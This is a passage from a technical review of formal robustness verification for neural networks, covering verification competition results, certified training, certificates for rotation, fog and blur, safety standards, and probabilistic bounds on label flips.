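| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
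| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Across the 16 benchmarks of the regular track, α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 of 2,699 properties, or 95%. This figure overstates the method's performance, because tiny sentence classifiers supply 40% of the properties. All 124 undecided properties concern image classifiers. The total also includes violations, which are often much easier to find than proofs. The Collins Aerospace network has by far the most inputs, but every answer for it was a counterexample.

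The small ACAS Xu aircraft networks are no longer very difficult to verify. When researchers first verified their properties, the calculations took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools decided all 186 verification problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

VGG-16 classifies ImageNet photographs. Its 18 properties allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values, so the table's last column of inputs describes only the hardest type. The benchmark's description does not include the radii. Proofs for 17 properties show that bound propagation can run on a network of this size, but they do not show what share of photographs it would certify at a useful radius.

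Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and use attention to weigh the patches against each other. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, then applies a softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Neither operation is piecewise linear like a ReLU, so a verifier needs other relaxations. To make verification feasible, the α,β-CROWN team built transformers with two or three layers and replaced one of the usual normalisation steps with a simpler one. These transformers classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

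The radius for the transformers was 1/255, or one brightness step. The team removed every image that a strong attack could flip or that a basic CROWN-like method could already certify. The 62.5% that α,β-CROWN proved is therefore a share of difficult cases, not the networks' certified accuracy. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images were filtered similarly, though some counterexamples remain in both sets.

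### Counterexamples that failed on replay

The organisers found in 2025 that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They reran every submitted counterexample in their own environment, where rounding sometimes moved an output back across the boundary. They therefore published two sets of scores, one requiring an exact violation on replay and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

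The tolerance raised the number of answers judged incorrect in the regular track from 62 to 495, of which 437 came from SobolBox. On the CIFAR-100 networks, the exact rule had credited the tool NNV with proving 190 of 200 properties and α,β-CROWN with finding counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 properties counted as both proven and violated. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs were judged incorrect, and NNV fell from first place to last on this benchmark.

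A proof that fails only under the tolerance may still be correct in exact arithmetic. Another possible explanation for NNV's results is that it can use conformal prediction for large networks. This statistical method is based on sampled outputs and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. α,β-CROWN won under both rules, and the difficulty led to the stricter 2026 checks described earlier.

### The 2026 competition

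In the next results, presented in July 2026, the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 properties, and now included VGG-16 and the vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 properties, or 94%, with one incorrect answer.

The hardest image benchmarks showed little progress. α,β-CROWN decided 177 TinyImageNet properties, up from 175 a year earlier, and 123 transformer properties, down from 125. It again decided all 18 VGG-16 properties, and this time it proved all 18. A random seed determines the pictures and pixels, so the 18 properties may have differed between the two years.

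The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. This would be a major advance if correct, but it needs an independent check before it counts as evidence that the method scales. The benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, a risk noted in the benchmark's description. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the regular track.

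The second-place verifier, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 properties without a detected error. It proved 111 properties of transformers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, adjustable ReLU slopes and mixed-integer programming, with its own branch-and-bound program for graphics processors. Writing a competitive verifier therefore takes much less effort than it used to, but Vibecheck failed on largely the same kinds of network as α,β-CROWN.

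Results from another entry, SuperSimple, suggest how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple runs an attack, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if these are inconclusive. It decided 1,551 properties, nearly half of the total, but only 544 of its answers were proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of this gap comes from how the test cases were selected. For example, SuperSimple proved nothing on TinyImageNet because the benchmark leaves out images that CROWN can certify.

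### Training networks for certification

Ordinary image classifiers usually have bounds too loose for any verifier to certify them at the perturbation radii common in research. Certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. At each training step, interval training propagates the perturbation set through the network as a box, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the worst outputs in the final box. That box contains every output the perturbations can produce, so a low enough loss proves the network robust on that training image.

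Interval training also penalises networks that are already robust. At e = 1 the worked network has a true minimum margin of 1.5, but its interval bound is −0.5, so interval training would change its weights. For example, multiplying both output weights by 0.8 gives y = 3.5 − 0.8(h1 + h2) and raises the interval bound to 0.3. The network is now easy to certify, but its output responds less to the input.

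The effect is stronger in a wide layer. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of w or −w and an uncertainty of r. The interval bound adds all the errors in the worst direction, which gives 1,000wr. Independent random changes of size r would largely cancel, typically shifting the neuron by only about 32wr. To keep the intervals from growing over many layers, training has to make the weights much smaller than the useful signal requires. This is a large part of why such networks lose clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unperturbed pictures.

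Later methods accept bounds that are not sound during training and leave the proof to a verifier afterwards. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, first searches for an adversarial example and then propagates only a small box around it. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, adds the loss from an attack to the loss from full interval propagation:

loss = (1 − w) × attack loss + w × interval loss

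With w = 1, this is ordinary interval training. A lower w preserves more of the network's accuracy but makes the later proofs harder.

Comparisons between these methods depend on how carefully researchers tune each one. CTBench, a benchmark published in 2024, trained and certified the methods under the same conditions. Older methods improved so much with better settings that much of the advantage claimed for newer ones disappeared.

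Ladner and colleagues report results for six recent networks trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Radii are L∞ distances, and all other figures are percentages.

| Test set | Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
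| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

At a radius of 2/255, the wider CIFAR-10 network has higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the standard one. It may still be more robust. If all the undecided pictures were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Across all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 pictures, which at 1,000 seconds each amounts to about 35 days of computation. Better training may therefore do little to raise certified accuracy unless verifiers also become faster.

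Most of the accuracy lost at 8/255 comes from the need for provable bounds, not from robustness itself. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. In 2017, Madry and colleagues trained a network against attacks at the same radius, without any certificate, and it reached about 87%, while the certifiable networks reach only 57%. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but a gap of 30 percentage points is too large to be due to architecture alone.

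Even the larger radius, 8/255, covers only weak accidental noise. If Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1.8 brightness steps, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture stay within 8/255 of their originals with a probability of about 97%. This probability drops quickly for stronger noise, and the certificate soon gives no useful limit on the flip probability P. At a radius of 2/255, the same 97% requires a standard deviation of less than half a brightness step.

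### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Verification need not take more computation on harder problems if the architecture limits how fast the output can change. In a Lipschitz-constrained network, the weights are constrained so that no layer can increase the L2 distance between two inputs, and therefore neither can the whole network, however many layers it has. The margin between two scores can change by at most √2 times the distance the input moves, so a margin of m gives a certified radius of m/√2. Computing this radius takes one ordinary run of the network.

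The product of layer constants is far too large in ordinary networks, but here it is at most 1 because every factor is at most 1. However, the constraint applies everywhere, even between pictures that nobody needs to certify. This lowers clean accuracy, because the scores can rise only slowly from one class to another and the network needs enough depth and width to fit the data.

Hu and colleagues extended this approach to ImageNet in 2023 and certified about a third of the test images at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. The proofs are deterministic and fast, but randomized smoothing certifies more images even at more than three times that radius. The competition has no comparable ImageNet figure for bound propagation, because results on 18 selected properties of VGG-16 are not a certified accuracy.

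### More memory and more processors

Memory limits verification as well as time. Standard programs for bound propagation keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds in the memory of a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons. Its billion weights take up about 4 gigabytes, and computing CROWN bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs required 26.8 gigabytes.

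Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques that developers use to train large models on several processors. In tensor parallelism, each processor holds part of a layer's weights and does part of the calculation. With two processors, the memory needed on each fell by half, to 13.5 gigabytes. But CROWN also needs bounds for the hidden neurons, and exact ones would require constant communication between the processors, so they used interval bounds instead. In networks with two hidden layers the final bounds hardly changed, but in one with six layers they were off by up to 792, which left them sound but practically useless.

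The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each processor keeps a share of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the processors exchange shares to assemble the full matrix, and they delete it afterwards. Every calculation is the same as on a single processor, so the bounds are identical to the last digit. On wide networks, the technique reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%.

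Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof for the competition's larger CIFAR-100 network, which has up to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs. Verifiers can already handle that network on one processor, so the test shows that the method works with branch and bound but doesn't show that it makes larger proofs possible. They used the layer with a billion weights only to test memory use.

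In the experiments, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN stores for each neuron were another bottleneck during branch and bound, taking more memory than the weights. Dividing the weights among more processors does not reduce this memory use, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin recommend dividing the slopes next.

Clip-and-Verify, described earlier, cuts away parts of the input box and so reduces the number of subproblems instead. The α,β-CROWN team added it to their verifier for the 2025 competition. They report that it more than halved both problem size and running time when proving the stability of neural controllers. The largest network this version of the verifier handled was VGG-16, but the competition results do not show whether clipping contributed to those proofs. The team's clearest reported gains are for controllers much smaller than VGG-16.

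### The distance to frontier models

Developers of the strongest language models rarely publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about 14 million times as many as the vision transformers, which are the more relevant comparison because they also use attention. Verifiers still fail on more than a third of the difficult cases for those small transformers, at a radius of one brightness step.

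More computing power alone would not close this gap. Bounds tend to loosen with every layer, and large language models have dozens of layers and are not trained to be certifiable. It is also unclear what the perturbation set should be for text, because rewording a sentence is not a small change to one number, as slightly darkening a pixel is.

The competition's sentence classifiers avoid the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. A fixed model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the network of about 4,000 parameters that classifies the list. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated typing errors and rewordings, converted them the same way, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the results. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays the same throughout 418 of these boxes and found violations in the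 other 662. A proof covers the generated rewordings, but other sentences with the same meaning may fall outside the box. A violation may be a point in the box that no actual sentence produces.

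## Can certificates cover natural changes such as rotation, blur or weather?

Certificates can cover some natural changes if a few numbers can describe them, such as an angle or a thickness of fog. Certificates for small changes to individual pixels cover almost none of them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. They write that even if one can prove that a photograph keeps its label when its pixel values change by less than 0.06, the user learns little about how robust the network is in rain.

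A change of 0.06 is about 15 of a digital picture's 255 brightness steps. Fog soon exceeds it. A simple model of fog mixes every pixel value x with a light grey:

x′ = (1 − t)x + 0.8t

where t is the thickness of the fog, from 0 to 1. A black pixel brightens by 0.8t, so a limit of 0.06 covers fog only up to t = 0.075. Movement is worse. If the edge of a white digit on a black background shifts by one pixel, some values jump from 0 to 1. An L∞ perturbation set large enough to contain the shifted digit would contain every possible picture.

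### Does robustness to small pixel changes carry over?

Early results were mixed on whether networks that withstand small pixel changes also cope better with natural changes such as weather. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network defended against attacks changed its label less often as pictures shifted and tilted. But Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training helps against noise and many kinds of blur, which mostly affect fine detail, and hurts in fog and at low contrast, where large areas change together. In 2021 Kireev and colleagues showed that adversarial training with a well-chosen radius improves average accuracy on corrupted pictures.

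These studies used corruptions that a program adds to clean pictures. Taori and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including unaltered photographs from new sources. Robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to the new photographs. The main thing that did help was training on larger and more varied data.

Recent work has not overturned this. In the PRBench comparison mentioned earlier, adversarial training helped against random changes drawn from a small ball around each picture, which does not include weather changes such as rain.

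In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Balunović, Baader and colleagues trained the same small network for handwritten digits in several ways, then shifted the digits by up to two pixels in each direction. An attack that tried 100 random shifts succeeded on 52% of digits after ordinary training, 45.5% after adversarial training on pixel changes, and 4% after training on shifted digits. Robustness to pixel changes alone therefore barely helped against shifts.

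Wu, Tagomori and colleagues slanted the digits instead in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 71.6%. Adversarial training on pixel changes raised accuracy on slanted digits to 79.5%, while training on slanted digits raised it to 96.5%, so training directly for a change works much better when the change is known in advance.

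A running system could also try to prove that no small pixel change alters the label of the rainy photograph itself, and accept the label only if the proof succeeds. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024), Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested this filter on ten classes of German traffic signs. It worked fairly well on clean pictures. In one example, accepting only certified predictions reduced correct predictions from about 90% of all pictures to 80%, and wrong ones from 8% to 2%. On geometrically distorted pictures, the networks were less accurate and the filter was worse at separating right from wrong predictions.

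Franco and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network's predictions are always certifiable sufficiently far from the training data. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. A straight line leading away from the data eventually stays in one region, where one label's lead over the others typically grows in proportion to the distance, until no small pixel change can overturn it. Pixel values have limits, so a real photograph may never get that far from the data. Even so, a certificate for an unfamiliar picture shows only that small changes won't alter the label, which may be wrong.

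### Describing the change by a few parameters

The main reply to the AMLAS objection is to change the perturbation set. In the fog formula, the original picture is fixed and only t varies. All the foggy versions lie on a straight line between the original and a plain grey picture. A verifier can treat the formula as an extra first layer that takes t and returns the picture, which reduces the effective input dimension from 784 to 1. Paterson and Calinescu, who co-wrote the AMLAS guidance, worked in the same year on a tool of this kind called DeepCert, which verifies image classifiers against haze, blur and changes in contrast.

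Interval bounds can be tighter when a natural change moves the inputs together. The network from the earlier example has margin y = 3.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs varied independently between −1 and 1, interval bounds gave only y ≥ −0.5. Suppose instead that a change in lighting sets both inputs to the same value t, which lies between −1 and 1. Then x1 + x2 is 2t and x1 − x2 is always 0, so y = 3.5 − ReLU(2t). Interval bounds now give y ≥ 1.5, which is the true minimum.

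This works only if the verifier tracks how both inputs depend on t. If it first computes a separate range for each input, it returns to the old box and the old bound of −0.5. Rotation makes the dependence between inputs harder to track because a pixel's value is a complicated function of the angle.

### DeepG: linear bounds on every pixel

Balunović and colleagues' verifier, DeepG, bounds each pixel with linear functions of the transformation's parameters, such as the rotation angle, which preserves the link between pixel values and parameters. To rotate a picture, a computer finds, for each pixel of the new picture, the point in the original that lands there. This point usually falls between pixels, so the computer mixes the values of the four nearest ones. It may then adjust the contrast and brightness.

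Earlier work propagated intervals through each of these steps, which lost precision every time. DeepG treats the whole sequence as one function. It divides the range of parameters into parts and, for each pixel and each part, finds a lower and an upper bound as follows:

1. Sample some parameter values and compute the pixel's value at each. Use linear programming to find the line that lies as close as possible below these values. Between the samples, the true value may still fall below the line.
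2. Find an upper limit on how far it can fall below the line. DeepG splits the parameter range into smaller pieces and bounds each one, using the value in the middle of the piece and a limit on how fast the value can change.
3. Lower the line by that amount. It now lies below the true value everywhere.

Balunović and colleagues give an example for one pixel in an image of a digit rotated by 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). At the sampled angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The first step gives the line 1.07 − 0.90 × angle, which touches the first and last samples. The second step shows that this line is too high by at most 0.10, so 0.97 − 0.90 × angle is a safe lower bound. The optimisation in the second step ensures that the bound holds for every angle in the range, so the random draws in the first step affect only how tight it is.

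DeepG then passes the bounds for all pixels to DeepPoly, the linear-bound verifier described earlier. The table shows some of the results. From each test set, 100 pictures were drawn, and the percentages are of those that were classified correctly. The attack again used 100 random transformations per picture. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes.

| Pictures | Changes allowed | Attack succeeded | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
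|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | rotation ±30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| Digits | shift ±2 pixels, both directions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| Digits | scale ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | scale ±20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

When rotation is the only change, either the attack finds a failure or the proof rules one out for nearly every CIFAR-10 picture. Combinations of changes are harder to certify. With four parameters, the attack found no failures among the digits, but DeepG certified only 34%, leaving about two thirds undecided. The number of parts needed to cover the range also multiplies with each added parameter. If each parameter's range is split into ten, one parameter requires 10 parts and four require 10,000.

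Training strongly affects these figures. For shifts of two pixels, DeepG certified 12% of digits after ordinary training, 20.2% after adversarial training on pixel changes and 46.5% after training on shifted digits. Combining the last two methods raised this to 77%. Robustness to pixel changes helps because the linear bounds include some pictures that no shift produces, and these extra pictures affect the network like pixel noise.

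The largest networks that Balunović and colleagues tried were two residual networks for CIFAR-10, with 312,000 and 558,000 neurons. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, DeepG certified 91.1% of pictures on the smaller network and 82.2% on the larger, but the larger one was only 40.2% accurate to begin with. Each picture took about 9 minutes on the smaller network and 28 on the larger. Computing the pixel bounds took only 25 seconds, so the neural network verifier limits the network size.

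### TSS: smoothing over the parameters

Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks because it needs only their outputs. In 2021 Li, Weber and colleagues introduced transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), which randomizes the transformation's parameters instead of adding independent noise to every pixel.

Brightness is the easiest case. If noise with standard deviation σ shifts all pixels by the same amount, the smoothing theorem applies to that single shift. With 100,000 samples that all agree, the vote stays the same for shifts of up to 3.8σ, or 0.38 for σ = 0.1, as long as no value is cut off at black or white. This limit does not depend on the number of pixels. By comparison, the ordinary L2 certificate with σ = 0.5 covered a change of only 0.005 per pixel in a large colour picture.

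Gaussian blur works similarly because blurs add up. Blurring a picture with variance a and then with variance b has the same effect as blurring it once with variance a + b. A blur cannot be negative, so a normal distribution does not fit, but an exponential distribution does. Suppose the random blur has a mean variance of m, and the picture already has a blur of a. This multiplies the probability of any set of total blurs by at most e^(a/m). The share of votes against the winning label can therefore grow from 1 − p_A to at most e^(a/m) × (1 − p_A), which stays below one half as long as

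a < m × ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A)))

If all 100,000 samples agree, the vote withstands blurs of up to 8.9m.

Rotations do not add up exactly. Each one mixes neighbouring pixels, so two turns of 5 degrees leave a slightly different picture from one turn of 10. TSS deals with this as follows:

1. Rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles covering the whole range.
2. Find an upper limit M on the L2 distance between the picture at any other angle and the nearest of these.
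3. Use ordinary smoothing, with Gaussian noise on every pixel, to compute a certified radius around each rotated picture.
4. If the vote returns the same label for all of them and every radius exceeds M, the label holds for the whole range.

Spacing the angles more closely makes M smaller, so moderate pixel noise is enough, but each additional angle needs its own votes. Li, Weber and colleagues certified that 30.4% of ImageNet pictures are classified correctly under any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. No earlier method had certified a meaningful share of pictures of this size against such changes.

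### Learned perturbation sets

Nobody has a short formula for rain or snow on a road sign. Wu and colleagues therefore use a generative model, a neural network that produces pictures, to define the perturbation set. The method has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of clean and changed pictures, and train a generator that takes a clean picture and a short list of numbers and returns a changed picture. The numbers are called latent inputs. Varying them varies the strength and form of the change.
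2. For a given test picture, use two further networks to predict the typical latent inputs and how much they vary.
3. Let the latent inputs lie anywhere within a radius δ of the typical ones, measured in units of that variation.
4. Connect the generator's output to the classifier's input and treat the two as one network. A verifier then has to show that no latent inputs within the radius change the label.

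The verification competition uses one of these combined networks, for slanted digits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists it as having 792 inputs. The clean picture takes up 784 of these and is fixed, so only the 8 latent inputs can vary.

Verification is difficult where the generator feeds into the classifier, because generators usually end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. A digit therefore adds 784 sigmoids to the problem, and a CIFAR-10 picture adds 3,072. Wu and colleagues start with a loose linear bound on each. When the verifier finds a counterexample, they check it against the true sigmoids. If it is spurious, they tighten the bounds for up to 30 of the sigmoids it violates and try again, doubling that limit each round. For slanted digits and one pair of networks, this raised the average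 radius they could prove from 0.139 to 0.157.

The table shows, for ordinarily trained classifiers, how many of 100 correctly classified pictures could be certified within 20 minutes each.

| Pictures | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits | slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
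| CIFAR-10 | blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. Theory suggests that a well-trained generator comes close to most real examples of the change, but Wu and colleagues warn that the necessary conditions may not hold in practice. They recommend inspecting the generated pictures and the counterexamples. They also trained their generators on pictures altered with code adapted from Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark, so their fog is artificial and a proof about it is at best indirect evidence about real fog.

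δ is also hard to interpret. Hawkins and colleagues say that a pixel limit is useful only once someone translates it into terms that matter for the application. A latent radius of 0.1 needs the same translation, because it doesn't correspond to any particular visibility in metres and represents different amounts of change in different pictures.

Some generators avoid this by taking physical quantities as inputs. In another competition benchmark, a network uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The benchmark's generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables for the surroundings. A proof over these inputs covers a range of positions and headings that an engineer can state in metres and degrees, but it still depends on how accurately the generator renders the taxiway.

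### Camera movement

The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes instead of a generator. A program can use the scan to compute what a camera would see from any nearby position. The classifiers recognise 20 kinds of object in pictures of 32 by 56 pixels. The properties to be verified cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or turns of about 0.00025 degrees. Ordinary vibration would move a robot's camera much further. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition uses the same ranges.

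The ranges are this small partly because of the benchmark's format. The benchmark gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. This turns a movement with one parameter into a box with 5,376 inputs and discards the information about how the pixels change together.

Many small proofs could together cover a realistic range. Covering camera movements of up to a centimetre either way would take a thousand proofs, each for a different starting position, which is feasible. Covering turns of up to a degree either way as well would bring the total to about four million.

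*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) replaces the box with linear bounds like DeepG's. A homography relates two pictures of the same flat surface taken from different camera positions. Since it gives every pixel's value as an explicit function of the camera's position and angle, the method needs no scan or generator. In a case study, the method revealed that a classifier for runways, which are nearly flat, had weaknesses to camera movement. Homographies don't hold for objects that stand out from the surface, because parts of these objects can hide or reveal other parts as the camera moves.

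Researchers are also extending such guarantees from image labels to robot actions. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) examines which movements a robot's control network can output when its camera view changes.

### Why white noise remains difficult

Scher and Trügler suggested modelling noise only along the few directions in which the data vary most. Certificates for rotation or fog also use few directions, but choose them from knowledge of the change itself. Covering fewer directions can make a proof far more useful for limiting the flip probability P. Suppose a camera's tilt is normally distributed around level with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, so that it stays within 2 degrees of level 99.994% of the time. If a proof covers rotations of up to 2 degrees, P is at most 0.006% for this kind of change. The earlier L∞ certificate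 for independent pixel noise gave practically no limit on P.

Independent noise on 784 pixels has 784 parameters, so 8 latent inputs cannot reproduce it. Real photographs combine rotation and noise, since a tilted camera also has a noisy sensor. A verifier can allow a small range for each pixel on top of the rotation, but then all the pixels vary independently again and the bounds loosen.

### What safety standards ask for

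AMLAS requires developers to verify every safety requirement by testing, formal verification or both. If they use a formal method, they must document why the property they proved adequately represents the requirement in the intended environment. They must also report the results in terms that a safety engineer can relate to that environment. A certificate for pixel changes of 0.06 would need a separate argument connecting it to rain, and the experiments above give little support for such an argument.

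The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing its own requirements since 2020. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) reports that, in its first roadmap, EASA planned for systems that assist pilots by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. In 2024 EASA published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks applicants to show that a trained model is stable under small input changes and robust in adverse conditions, throughout its intended operating conditions. It accepts formal methods, alongside testing, as support for this. Local certificates alone are unlikely to satisfy the guidance, since each covers only inputs close to one particular input.

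Proofs are easier to apply when the inputs are physical measurements, because an engineer can compare the limits in the proof directly with the accuracy of the sensors. In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for learned systems. A competition benchmark from Collins Aerospace contains networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values. In one kind of property, between 2 and 16 of these values can vary by 5% to 40%. Another kind requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie within given limits.

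ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It covers four kinds of property. Stability means that the output stays the same, or nearly so, throughout a region of inputs, as in the certificates described here. Sensitivity is how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input, and relevance is which inputs influence the output. Reachability concerns the states that a system can get into when a network controls it over many steps. The standard does not prescribe a radius or a list of weather conditions, so developers have to choose the region and justify it for their application.

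## Can one prove that the flip probability is small?

If only a few inputs vary, verifiers can prove that the flip probability P is below a threshold t, as Scher and Trügler proposed. When every pixel of a picture is noisy, the deterministic proofs described below succeed only if the noise is very weak. A method that handles harder cases uses sampling for part of the calculation.

### The bound from a certified region

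As mentioned at the start, a certificate for a region S already limits P:

P ≤ probability that the perturbation lies outside S

Bounding the flip probability P by the probability that a perturbation leaves the certified region works well for a camera's tilt, which has one parameter, but it fails for dense noise. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 is added to each value, the noise has an L2 length of about 0.12 × √3072 = 6.7, which is 13 times a certified radius of 0.5. The probability that the noise stays within that radius is about 10^−2791, so the bound on P is practically 1.

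The true P may be tiny even when the bound is large. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance 0.5, the earlier formula gives a P of about 0.000015 for any number of inputs. With the same radius and σ, the bound rises from 0.00003 for one input to 0.067 for ten and 0.63 for twenty.

We cannot improve the bound if we know only the radius, because another network could have the same certified radius and return a different label everywhere outside the ball, which would make its P practically 1. A better bound has to use more information about the network, such as the directions in which its margin falls.

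### PROVEN: linear bounds and random noise

CROWN and similar verifiers compute this information when they construct a certificate. They find a linear function Ax + c that is never above the margin within a box around the original input. A worst-case proof needs only the function's smallest value in the box. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead computes the probability that the function is positive when x is random. The margin is positive whenever the function is, so this probability is a lower bound on 1 − P for a network with two labels. With ten labels, one can bound the probability of losing to each of the nine rivals and add the nine bounds to bound P.

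The calculation is easier than for the network itself, because a linear function of the input is just a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the changes to the values are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P ≤ exp(−m² / (2ε²‖A‖²))

where m is the value of the linear function at the original input, which must be positive, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients.

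Suppose all 3,072 coefficients are 0.01 or −0.01. The worst perturbation lowers the function by 3,072 × 0.01 × ε, or 30.7ε, so m must exceed 30.7ε for a worst-case proof. Random changes mostly cancel, so the inequality shows that P is at most 0.01% when m is only 2.4ε. With the same linear function, the noise could therefore be 13 times as large.

In practice the gain is much smaller, because the linear function is valid only in the box for which the verifier computed it. A larger ε requires a larger box, and therefore a new linear function with looser bounds. Weng and colleagues compared the largest ε they could certify in the worst case with the largest ε at which they could prove that P is at most 0.01%. The table gives averages over ten pictures for ReLU networks.

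| Pictures | Hidden units per layer | Layers | Worst case | P at most 0.01% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,024 | 2 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% |
| Digits | 1,024 | 4 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 5 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 7 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% |

Accepting a higher P hardly increases ε. For the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, guaranteeing only that the label stays the same at least 5% of the time raises ε from 0.00264 to 0.00265. The linear bounds, rather than the inequality about random sums, keep ε small there.

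Anderson and Sojoudi found the same limit in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*. For a digit network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, the worst-case radius was 0.024. With a permitted failure probability of 0.1%, PROVEN guaranteed an average margin of 44 at that radius, but only −111 at 0.05 and −729 at 0.1. Raising the permitted failure probability to 25% improved the value at 0.05 only to −107. Anderson and Sojoudi's own sampling method, whose guarantees hold at a given confidence level, guaranteed a positive margin at a radius of 0.5.

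Gaussian noise needs no inequality, because a weighted sum of Gaussian values is itself Gaussian, even if the values are correlated. But it causes a further problem, because it has no maximum size and the linear function is a valid bound only inside the box. Weng and colleagues extend the box at least three standard deviations in each direction so that it contains 99.7% of the noise, but that percentage applies to a single value. If the noise is independent across 3,072 values, about eight of them will typically fall outside, and the probability that all of them stay inside is only 0.02%. The resulting bound on P is therefore not proven.

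One can repair it by adding the probability of leaving the box to the bound. To keep this probability below 0.01% for 3,072 values, the box must extend about 5.5 standard deviations in each direction. For σ = 0.12, the linear bound would have to hold while every pixel changes by up to 0.66, or two thirds of the range from black to white. This is about 250 times the largest ε in the table for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. For a single linear network, the method would give almost exactly the 0.000015 of the earlier example, but ordinary deep networks are far from linear over such a box.

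### Splitting the input space

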